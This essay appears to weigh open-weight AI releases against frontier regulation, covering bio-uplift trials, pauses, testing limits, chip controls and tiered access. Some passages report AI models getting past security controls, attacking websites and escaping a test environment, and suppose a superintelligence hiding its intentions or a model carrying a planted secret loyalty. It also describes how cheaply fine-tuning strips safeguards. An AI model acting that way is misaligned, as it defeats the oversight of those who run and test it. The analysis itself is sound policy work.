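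Powerful states may also gain more from open weights than hobbyists do. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, discusses why AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers and how states could retrain open models such as GLM and Kimi into billion-dollar cyber weapons. A free model would save a state some of the cost of building its own, but few others could afford to turn it into a weapon on that scale.

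### A laboratory trial with beginners

In biology, a model can give instructions, but somebody still has to carry them out in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested how much the instructions help. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

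The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The group with AI succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

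This is better evidence than a model's answers to exam questions about viruses, because the participants had to do the physical lab work themselves. It makes it less likely that the models of mid-2025 could turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist. But only nine people completed the sequence, too few for a precise comparison. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI nearly tripling it.

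The trial didn't test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills, and the models it used are now old. Given the usual lag, those models are a reasonable guide to what open models could do by early 2026, but not to what people will be able to download in 2027. So far, published weights seem to have spread the ability to hack much further than the ability to start an epidemic.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

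If a future model made mass killing easy, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks societies might have to choose between devastation and very intrusive government. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both good and bad). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

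Nick Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home from common materials. In reality they need scarce uranium or plutonium and large facilities, which governments can watch. Nobody could have been sure in advance that physics would make them so difficult to build.

The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing an attack, and no authority can make all countries cooperate. People also have such varied motives that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could.

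Even if very few people would carry out a mass killing, a model that taught them how could greatly increase the danger. Suppose one person in a million would do it if they knew how, which is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If the attack needs a skill that only one person in 100,000 has, and having the skill is unrelated to wanting to use it, the expected number of people who are both willing and able is 0.08. If a model gave everyone the skill, that number would be 8,000.

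Howard's trust in ordinary people doesn't resolve this, because nearly everyone in the example is harmless. His other argument, that a society using AI would defend itself better, could resolve it if defence were cheap and fast enough. A model also probably couldn't supply everything an attacker needs. If the attack still required a scarce material or machine, governments could monitor that instead of the whole population.

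If no such obstacle remained, Bostrom thinks only extremely effective preventive policing and stronger global governance could keep a vulnerable world safe. He imagines a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for signs of an attack, and officers intervene before it happens. He recognises that surveillance on this scale could help a tyrant stay in power.

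This scenario is extreme, but it raises a problem for openness advocates because a destructive ability differs from the kinds of power they want to spread. Millions of people can use legal advice or a coding assistant to compete with a powerful company or challenge an official. If ten million people could each start an epidemic, they couldn't use that ability to restrain anybody without risking disaster, and the government would have a strong reason to watch all of them.

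### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander thinks governments will act well before anything so extreme. In his August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that people resent even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but will accept very large ones after it starts. He cites 9/11, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. The September 11 attacks fit his argument especially well because the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, became law 45 days later, and Congress went on to renew many powers that were due to expire after four years.

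He concludes that safety advocates should demand action in advance only where waiting for a first incident would be too late. A superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so people should prepare for that now. Criminals with open models would be far less careful. He predicts that they would do perhaps billions of dollars of damage and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI", so safety advocates would only waste goodwill by fighting for the ban beforehand.

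Alexander expects biology to follow a similar course. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so someone's anthrax letters might kill two people instead of one. He thinks even that would lead governments to ban everything.

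He admits that this might fail, because bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly. There might be no attempt at all between the time AI doubles the effectiveness of an attack and the time it multiplies it by a thousand. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attempts happen at random at a steady average rate, the chance of getting no warning is:

| Time for effectiveness to double | Time from 2 to 1,000 times as effective | Chance of no attempt, at one every two years | Chance of no attempt, at two a year |
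|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 years | 1% | Almost none |
| 4 months | 3 years | 22% | 0.3% |
| 2 months | 18 months | 47% | 5% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% | 22% |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and effectiveness may rise in jumps instead of doubling steadily. The table is also too optimistic in one way, because an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators discover that AI helped. Alexander replies that better AI would probably also encourage more attempts, which would move the risk towards the last column, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. He's probably right about hacking, but it's less clear that a government alarmed by hacking would do anything about viruses.

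Alexander also leaves open what kind of ban a frightened government would write, and mostly asks whether it would arrive in time. Someone worried about concentrated power also needs to know whether the ban would apply to the army and the security services, whether a court could review it, and when it would end. Legislators rarely settle such questions well when they have only a few weeks.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, agree that one serious misuse "could end openness altogether", but they draw the opposite lesson and want stronger safeguards, better public defences and common standards for release before that happens. Supporters of open weights have a selfish reason to listen, because they have the most to lose from a panic. But the safeguards aren't ready. Researchers have tried to build models that resist tampering, but a recent preprint found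 that no current method withstands every attack, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary (2026) of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### How governments reacted in the autumn

Black October was a partial test of Alexander's prediction. The United States didn't ban open models, and in November a White House official repeated the administration's support for them. This suggests that a month of alarming news isn't always enough to bring about a ban, but it doesn't refute Alexander, because researchers using closed models found the best-known flaws and the damage was limited.

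China moved further towards restriction. In October its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft might also restrict use of "world-leading" language models abroad. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before release, and Alibaba didn't publish the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

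These changes should make it harder for criminals to get the next good hacking model. They also show how a safety measure can concentrate power. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, says Beijing increasingly sees such abilities as strategic assets. An export ban would cut foreign users off from the newest models, but the Chinese government, the one Amodei fears most, could still use them.

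Some American legislators would rather write emergency powers in advance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, includes an authority to shut down AI systems in an emergency, Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2*. Drafting such a power before a crisis gives legislators time to set limits on it. But an official appointed by the commerce secretary would enforce the act, and states would permanently lose the right to pass some laws of their own. If that official misused the authority or refused to use it, no state could step in.

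### When a closed model causes the emergency

Openness advocates reply that keeping weights secret doesn't prevent emergencies either, and events in summer 2026 support them. OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its models had also got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Ding and Anderson report that K3 also escaped from a British government test environment but didn't try to break into other companies' sites.

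A worse failure could occur if most banks, hospitals and ministries relied on three companies' models and someone stole the weights of one or planted a secret loyalty in it. A thief would have a frontier model without safeguards, while many of those responding would have only what the other two companies let them use. If the affected model had to go offline, everyone who depended on it would lose it at once. A government could then plausibly claim that it had to take over the companies to keep the country running.

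Safety advocates can answer that a closed model's developer can switch it off, as long as the weights haven't leaked, which could make the emergency much shorter. But that ability also makes it easy for a government to take control, as the June order to Anthropic showed. An official who wanted to keep a model for the government alone could begin with a similar order.

To stop people from using an open model, a government would have to find copies on private computers and persuade other countries to do the same. It would probably fail, which is reassuring if the government is the threat but frightening if the model can help someone start a pandemic. A serious attempt would require surveillance closer to the kind Bostrom describes. If a closed model caused an emergency, one government could take control of a few companies quickly and with little public debate. A government would find it harder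 to use an emergency caused by an open model in this way, but its attempt to control the model could affect everyone who owns a computer.

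## How each remedy can weaken the other

A government could adopt both remedies by regulating frontier developers while leaving everyone free to publish weights. But many safety rules work only while a developer controls its model, so they stop working for that model once its weights are published. Some rules would also restrict the publishing of weights without mentioning it, because a capable open model couldn't meet them.

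### Monitoring ends at the download

A law can require the developer of a closed model to suspend attackers' accounts or limit how much customers use it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do neither, as the London law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026).

Regulators may not know who is using an open model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, and had to ask Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor for documents. In the foreword to their joint report, the chairmen point out that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Replacing the model can then take months.

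Governments can put duties on the businesses that use these copies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the example of the EU's revised product liability directive, under which a company that sells an AI product under its own name, or substantially modifies one, is liable for its defects as if it were the manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It therefore gives a bank a reason to check the open model behind its chatbot, but does nothing about a criminal who runs the same model at home. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards uses far too little computing to count as significant.

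Closed models have this weakness too if customers can fine-tune them. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, through OpenAI's paid interface. But OpenAI could inspect its customers' training examples or stop offering the service, which it couldn't do for a model whose weights it had published.

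Strict rules for closed models can also drive users towards models that nobody monitors. *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, in Dawn, reports that after the US suspended access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026, the founder of a music start-up called the episode a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The suspension order can't explain most of that fall, because it came only on 12 June, and open models were already cheaper. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy. Still, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned at that month's G7 summit that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing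 Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. An order meant to keep a capable model away from foreigners may move them to models the US doesn't control.

### When only the closed developers pause

Suppose the closed developers stop improving their models for twelve months from 1 January. The open developers are four months behind and keep improving at the closed developers' previous pace. By 1 May the best open model is as good as the best closed one. By the end of the year it has reached the level the closed developers would have reached at the start of September without the pause. The year-long pause therefore delays the world's best model by only four months, and anyone can now download that model and retrain it.

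An openness advocate might welcome this, because the closed developers have lost their lead and power is more evenly spread. But the pause no longer limits what AI can do, so someone who wanted a year for safety research before more capable models arrived would get four months.

The timeline depends on how far behind the open developers are and whether they can keep up their pace with nobody to follow. The last column of this table gives that distance in months of progress at the old pace.

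| Open models' lag when the pause starts | Open developers' speed, compared with the old frontier pace | Time until they catch up | Position after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | The same | 4 months | 8 months past the paused models |
| 4 months | Half | 8 months | 2 months past |
| 4 months | A quarter | 16 months | 1 month behind |
| 7 months | The same | 7 months | 5 months past |
| 7 months | Half | 14 months | 1 month behind |

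A seven-month lag is realistic if closed developers use their best models internally for three months before releasing them. The slower speeds are plausible too. If distillation can't let Chinese developers match the American frontier, as Amodei argued in his July post for Anthropic, open developers would slow down as they approached the paused models, because they would have little more to gain from distilling them. Open developers might also need more chips to lead than to follow, in which case effective chip controls would make a pause last longer.

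Uren doubts that copying matters so much. He cites OpenAI's Dean Ball, who didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance, and Nathan Lambert, who thinks distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. Ball's opinion is somewhat more credible because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

Open developers could join a pause. Axios reported that in August, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. But pausing training for a year would be a much larger commitment.

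Closed developers can make the same calculation, and a company that expects to lose its lead in May has a strong reason to resume work in April or to insist that governments stop the open developers too. A pause that bound only closed developers would therefore probably end early or lead to calls for a ban on open models.

### A test that a capable open model cannot pass

Amodei wants the same safety tests for open and closed models. Suppose a tester examines one of each, and they are equally good at hacking and refuse the same requests. The closed model's developer keeps control of its filters and can suspend attackers, so the tester can count these safeguards in the model's favour. Anyone who downloads the open model can remove its safeguards, so the tester has to judge it as if it had none. If their hacking ability is above the legal limit, the open model fails while the closed one may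 pass, so the tests in effect ban open models above that limit.

The July tests of K3 by AISI and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggest where a limit might fall. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control of their target in 20 of 41 tasks on average. K3 never did, though its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. If the limit had been set at the level of the American models, K3 could have passed because it was too weak to be dangerous, while an open model as strong as the American ones would have failed. A stricter limit might have caught K3 too, since K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts.

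A fixed limit would also widen the gap between open and closed models. Open models could improve only until they reached the limit, while closed models with good safeguards kept improving. Two years after reaching it, the best legal open model might be about two years behind instead of four months. A government could raise the limit as defenders repaired their software, but openness would then depend on the government's willingness to do so.

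Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Amodei replies that testing should decide, with less capable models exempt. That reply is fair for the great majority of models, but at the frontier it works only if somebody can build a highly capable open model that can pass the tests.

Safeguards that survive retraining aren't ready. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by AISI that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them even from GLM-5.3, a much larger and newer model, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

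Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights looks more promising, because then there is nothing to unlock. A developer could remove certain virology texts from the training data or, if the model kept that knowledge in a separate module, publish the model without that module. Amodei mentions research on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as a possible way to make open models safer. Anyone who wanted to restore the knowledge would have to find it and teach it to the model, which takes more skill than removing a refusal. The approach will probably work less well for hacking, since finding flaws in programs requires much the same knowledge as writing programs. Open models that know little about viruses might therefore eventually pass a fair test, while those that are very good at programming would still fail.

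Somebody also has to choose the limit. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy in several countries, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. Mishcon de Reya thinks a capability threshold with exemptions for small developers is the right structure, but doesn't want AI labs to set the threshold alone. A lab that sells closed models would gain from a low limit, and a chip maker would gain from a high one.

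### Which models the US government tests

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from US government testing. White House officials told American AI companies this at a closed meeting on 4 August, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The sources were anonymous and the administration hadn't published its testing framework, so outsiders couldn't check the wording. Hess reported that American open models were exempt too.

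The exemption covers only the government's voluntary review, and government scientists test Chinese open models outside it. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released it.

The exemption probably made little difference to Moonshot, which could have ignored a voluntary American programme. But the timing of a test affects what officials can do with the results. If they find weak safeguards in a closed model, its developer can delay the release or fix them later. Officials found that K3's safeguards allowed attempted attacks, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule. American companies may also wonder why they should wait for a review when their Chinese competitors don't.

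### What chip controls cannot hold back

Chip controls limit what a country can train, but published weights let it use a model someone else trained. An organisation with the 12 to 16 chips needed to run K3 benefits from a project that used thousands. Running a model of a given ability also becomes cheaper with time. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A chip quota that makes a certain ability hard to use today may have little effect in two years.

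Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China, so their release doesn't help China get around American controls. But if OpenAI or Google published the weights of its best model, that would help China get around them, because the Chinese army could run the model on whatever chips it had. Howard's strong version of openness therefore conflicts directly with Amodei's plan to keep powerful AI away from authoritarian governments.

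Chinese developers also still have a lot of chips despite the controls. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could repeat DeepSeek's training of V4-Pro in two weeks. A run as large as Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 would take about three months. These figures assume that Moonshot used every chip for training and nothing failed, but they help explain how a Chinese company could stay within months of the frontier. Just Security argues that Moonshot's successes expose the limits of a strategy built on denying China technology, because the spread of models is much harder to contain than that of physical goods.

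Tighter chip controls could still weaken openness. Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, and a shortage of chips makes their releases later or less capable. Controls meant only to slow the Chinese army would therefore also slow the main suppliers of open models to European hospitals and American start-ups. Developers elsewhere could replace them only by publishing models of the same quality.

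### Moving the controls into the chips

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restrictions on open weights target the wrong thing. His April 2026 paper starts with the countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the groups of data centres where anyone can rent computing, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. The US has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. For most other countries, open weights are one of the few ways to run advanced AI under their own control.

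If governments restrict those weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use unapproved copies, rely more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules. The danger would remain but officials would see less of it, which is the paradox in his title.

His evidence for this is mixed. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But evading an employer's rules is different from evading a government restriction on open weights. He also describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This is a better example of evasion, but it concerns hardware, which is what he would rather control.

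Gomes would leave weights in circulation and build safeguards into new AI chips. One design, FlexHEG, puts a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip's owner is following the rules. It could prove to an inspector that a training run stayed under a computing limit, without revealing the model or the data.

He would start by having chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size. The most capable models could run only on registered installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would also have to report periodically to a licensing authority or lose some of their abilities. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would negotiate standards and investigate suspicious patterns of computing.

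Registered installations are hard to reconcile with open weights, because a model that anyone may download and copy can't be limited to installations an authority has registered. Gomes would apply this requirement at roughly the level of current frontier models, so his plan would keep the strongest models closed, even though he presents it as a way to make openness safer.

The training records would also miss the modifications that worry him most, because removing safeguards takes far less computing than any sensible threshold. People can run smaller models on ordinary computers, without data-centre chips.

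Much of the hardware isn't ready either. Most existing secure environments for running a model use general-purpose processors, and in one study Gomes cites, AI chips were on average 12 times as fast as those processors. Chips without the new controls will also keep working for years. Gomes accepts this and compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which took years but worked.

### Who would hold the switch

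The order that suspended Fable and Mythos couldn't stop downloaded models. If chips lost functionality whenever a licensing authority refused to renew their licenses, whoever controlled that authority could stop those models too. A hospital that kept its own copy of K3 to avoid depending on anyone would then depend on the authority.

Gomes cites warnings that governments could use such controls to watch legitimate research or shut down the competitors of companies they favour, and that even allied countries might refuse to buy chips with a remote off-switch. He would therefore require several parties to approve, with cryptographic signatures, any order to slow or disable chips. Independent auditors could check a tamper-evident record of every order, and the rules would expire unless the parties renewed them. Civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body and could challenge its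 decisions.

How well this works depends on who signs. Suppose five governments each hold a key and an order needs three signatures. Three allies could then disable everyone else's chips. If all five have to sign, any one of them can protect an army or a company that breaks the rules by refusing to sign. The nuclear agency has a similar weakness. It can report a country to the UN Security Council, but the US and China, which have the most AI computing power, each have a veto there. Shared keys also wouldn't stop the American government from ordering Nvidia to build a separate control into its chips.

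The records are much less dangerous than the switch because no one could use them to turn off a hospital's server. If several countries could read them, the records might expose a company or government secretly training a far more powerful model.

### Whether a government could enforce a ban

Other proposals would restrict the weights themselves. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, raises awkward cases for a ban on Chinese models: an American company running one on its own servers, an American start-up improving one, or someone hosting a modified version in Europe. Legislators would have to decide how much a developer must change a Chinese model before it no longer counts as Chinese, and a start-up could then make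 just enough changes to escape the ban.

A ban would work best against companies that operate openly. The US could order Hugging Face to remove a model and cloud companies to stop renting it out, and most large businesses would obey. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese developers give weights away to sell the technology around them. A government could block those sales more easily than it could block the weights, which would still be available.

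This approach has limits. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, yet anyone can download its models. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, and downloading a model doesn't supply the company with anything. The listing may still discourage cautious businesses, since the National Law Review warns that how a company interacts with a Chinese model can create a risk of breaking export rules.

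Governments have more power over weights before anyone publishes them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Requiring a licence to export weights would be a poor chokepoint for anyone who wants to preserve openness. Just Security points out that developers would have to check who was downloading a model, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. American courts might also intervene. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should protect free speech regardless.

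One precedent is the US attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which Gomes says failed because people could copy the code so easily. Frontier weights are harder to produce than encryption software, so a government can stop its own developers from releasing new ones, but for the best Chinese models that power belongs to the Chinese government.

### How open models can help regulators

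Regulators need advice from people who don't work for the companies they regulate, and open models make it easier to become an expert without joining a lab. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Once the weights were public, a university with enough computing power could run any test. Someone who has spent a year breaking open models' safeguards can tell a legislature which of a closed developer's promises to doubt. They still can't inspect the company's unreleased models, and what they learn from K3 may not apply to Claude.

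Testing closed models can also help people prepare for open ones. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, so public tests of Opus 4.6 gave software companies about four months' warning of the hacking ability anyone would be able to download. If a law made closed developers publish such test results, defenders would know which flaws to look for first.

Open models can make it easier to enforce rules against closed ones. A regulator who suspends a dangerous closed model may disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on it. If those users can switch to an open model for a few weeks, the suspension does less harm and the developer has a weaker argument against it.

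## Proposals that combine wide access with frontier regulation

OpenAI has publicly backed both remedies. It signed the July letter against restricting open weights and days later endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". Since the remedies can undermine each other, its support might mean that a government can adopt both, or only that neither statement required OpenAI to give up much.

### What OpenAI's two endorsements show

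OpenAI has long published the weights of some models and restricted access to others. In a comment to an agency of the US Commerce Department, it defended offering GPT-3 through a paid interface, saying this let it adjust access if the model turned out to have harmful uses. It had also published the weights of other models, including Whisper, which transcribes speech. Before either of the July 2026 statements, OpenAI had called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

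A government could act on both statements now by leaving open models unrestricted, as the letter on Microsoft's website asks, and starting to develop tools for slowing AI research, as "Pacing the Frontier" asks.

But neither commits OpenAI to much. It can support open weights without publishing another model, and support a slowdown without having to slow down before its rivals do. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique, which is awkward for a company whose competitors may be copying its models. But it also supports "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, so OpenAI gives up little there too.

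Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) raises the question of whether the companies meant it. OpenAI deserves a little credit for signing, because free Chinese models threaten its prices, but less if, as the New York Times reported, it was also pressing for restrictions on them.

The difficult case is an open model as capable as those whose development governments want to slow. In the endorsement that Mowshowitz reprints, OpenAI says it hopes to work on pacing with other labs and "the open-source community". OpenAI thereby acknowledges the problem but doesn't say whether an open developer would have to withhold its weights. Others have proposed more specific answers.

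### Publishing the weights after a delay

A government could let developers publish powerful models, but only after a waiting period. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on open-source AI*, starts with a strong presumption in favour of open source. Ideally, he would like open models to stay a year or two behind the frontier, so that people have time to prepare for the dangers. When he wrote, he thought they already were, so he saw no need for a rule. If they caught up, he would require a period of "responsible disclosure", when people could use the new model, perhaps through a paid interface, to improve their defences before the developer released the weights. The lag is now probably between four and eight months, so he might now support that requirement.

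Ngo credits the idea to Sam Marks, and *Thoughts on open source AI* explains it in detail, though its author only half endorses it. The plan borrows from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the people affected, gives them time to fix it and then publishes. When Google broke SHA-1, a method many programs used to check that nobody had altered a file, it gave them 90 days to stop using it. For an AI model, the procedure has four steps:

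1. Evaluators find out what new harm the model could do in public hands. They can retrain it, connect it to other software and combine it with the best closed models, as the public could.
2. They report the dangers to the government, an independent monitor or the people at risk.
3. Those people prepare. If the model writes convincing phishing emails, someone releases a free tool that detects them. If it can help a beginner make a virus, the government shuts down DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders, or forces them to start.
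4. Once somebody certifies that society can cope, the developer may publish the weights.

The post leaves open who should test or certify models. A model like Llama 2 would pass at once because it creates no serious new danger, but one that taught people an unstoppable attack would never pass.

Ngo and Marks disagree about deadlines. In Marks's version, a developer waits ten years if the defence takes ten years to build. Companies that should be preparing could therefore delay, and the post suggests fining those that do. Ngo wants a fixed waiting period, because bureaucracy and special interests could otherwise delay a release indefinitely. But the right length depends on the danger. Six months is enough to repair a lot of software, but even the fastest vaccine took longer. One compromise would be a fixed period that an independent body could extend only by publishing evidence that a particular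 defence wasn't ready.

One reader of the post objected that the rule would be a ban in practice, because nobody can rule out every new harm, small developers can't afford the tests, and nobody gains anything by certifying a model as safe. The reply was that the rule would cover only large training runs. That protects small developers but doesn't answer the other two complaints.

The post's guess is that within a few years the best models will be able to cause disasters that nobody could prevent in time. If so, the procedure would become "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If openness advocates are right that such dangers are far off, models would be tested and then released. Both sides could therefore accept the same rule while expecting different results, provided they trust whoever runs the tests.

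The procedure also relies on a trustworthy closed model that is well ahead of the open one and can help people build defences. If the open model caught up, defenders would have nothing better than the attackers had. Ngo's version would be less vulnerable to this problem, because the waiting period would itself create a lag between the two models.

A waiting period also increases the lead of the company that trained the model. Suppose the company uses a model internally for three months, sells access for six and then publishes the weights. If capability doubles every four months and the company keeps improving its internal models, they will by then be nearly five times as capable as the one the public can download.

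### Sorting models into tiers

A government could decide how open each model may be according to how dangerous it is, instead of delaying every model. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute set the danger thresholds and testing methods. A developer would argue, with evidence, that releasing a particular model was safe. Specialists would advise on subjects such as biology, as chemists already advise the international organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

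Most models would stay open. If a model was above a threshold but useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as approved researchers can use the medical records in the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a protected environment without getting the weights. According to the report, some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

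*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts AI systems into three tiers by purpose. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone can download its deliberately limited models. Tier 2 is for research and development, and users may have to identify themselves as the models become more capable. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only approved organisations can use, without receiving the weights.

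A system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of the field it works in, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest score decides its tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>field</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

A coding assistant that scores 2, 3, 1 and 2 is therefore in Tier 3, because it can work for long periods without supervision.

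This rule is cautious, but a model's autonomy depends heavily on its harness, the software around it. Somebody could download a Tier 2 model and build a Tier 3 system with it the same day. If regulators scored the weights by the most autonomous system anyone could build, few capable models would remain in Tier 2. Toh and Jain also say that a model whose safeguards people can remove should get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until its developer has better evidence. Since nobody has safeguards that reliably survive retraining, a strict regulator could use this provision to close most of the middle tier.

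They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. An international standards organisation would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. They admit that some developers will publish dangerous models anyway, and that restricting frontier access "concentrates capability in fewer hands".

Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, wrote the newest framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It divides models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model with basic documentation. The developer releases a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and suspends the release of a red one.

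The zone depends on four things judged together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what an expert could make it do by retraining it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Developers should therefore test their model before release by removing its safeguards and training it for dangerous tasks. They should also compare it with tools people already have, because a model that adds nothing to those tools adds little risk. Models well below the frontier get simpler checks.

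An advantage of including society's defences is that a model could move from yellow to green without changing, because software companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit. But published weights spread to other countries, and a release that is safe for a country with good hospitals and well-maintained computers may endanger one without them. Regulators would have to consider the countries least able to defend themselves, and far fewer models would be green by that standard.

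Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. According to Z.ai, the company first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. The result was mixed, since Anthropic's researchers later got around the model's safeguards with simple techniques. The stages gave some defenders a head start, but Z.ai alone decided whether to release the model.

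### Sharing frontier AI without publishing it

Tiers still leave the most capable models with a few companies. Forethought would let more people use those models while the weights stay private. It argues that a terrorist or a hostile government is more likely to get a dangerous capability if many people can use it, but that anyone with sole access is in the best position to stage a coup. Giving nobody access is safe only if the safeguards work, because an executive who found a way around them would be the only person with the capability.

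Companies would first disclose what their models can do, including models they use only internally, and who is using them with how much compute. They would give this information to employees, government officials, legislators from all the main parties and independent auditors. The auditors would need enough access to check it.

Access would then depend on the capability. Defenders would get hacking tools first. Auditors and employees could use the AI that does AI research, so they would have the means to find any secret loyalty someone planted. Board members, auditors, every political party and foreign governments would still get help with political strategy that was too disruptive to release publicly.

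People with access would also watch one another. Someone using AI to find software flaws might hide one to use in an attack, so several people or a monitoring system would track each flaw until it was fixed. An AI company's executives and the staff who do a model's final training wouldn't be among these defenders, because they are well placed to plant a secret loyalty in the model.

Finally, some of the people with access would have power over decisions. A contract might give the company and the government each a veto over a dangerous project. Forethought's historical example is the Quebec Agreement of the Second World War, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons.

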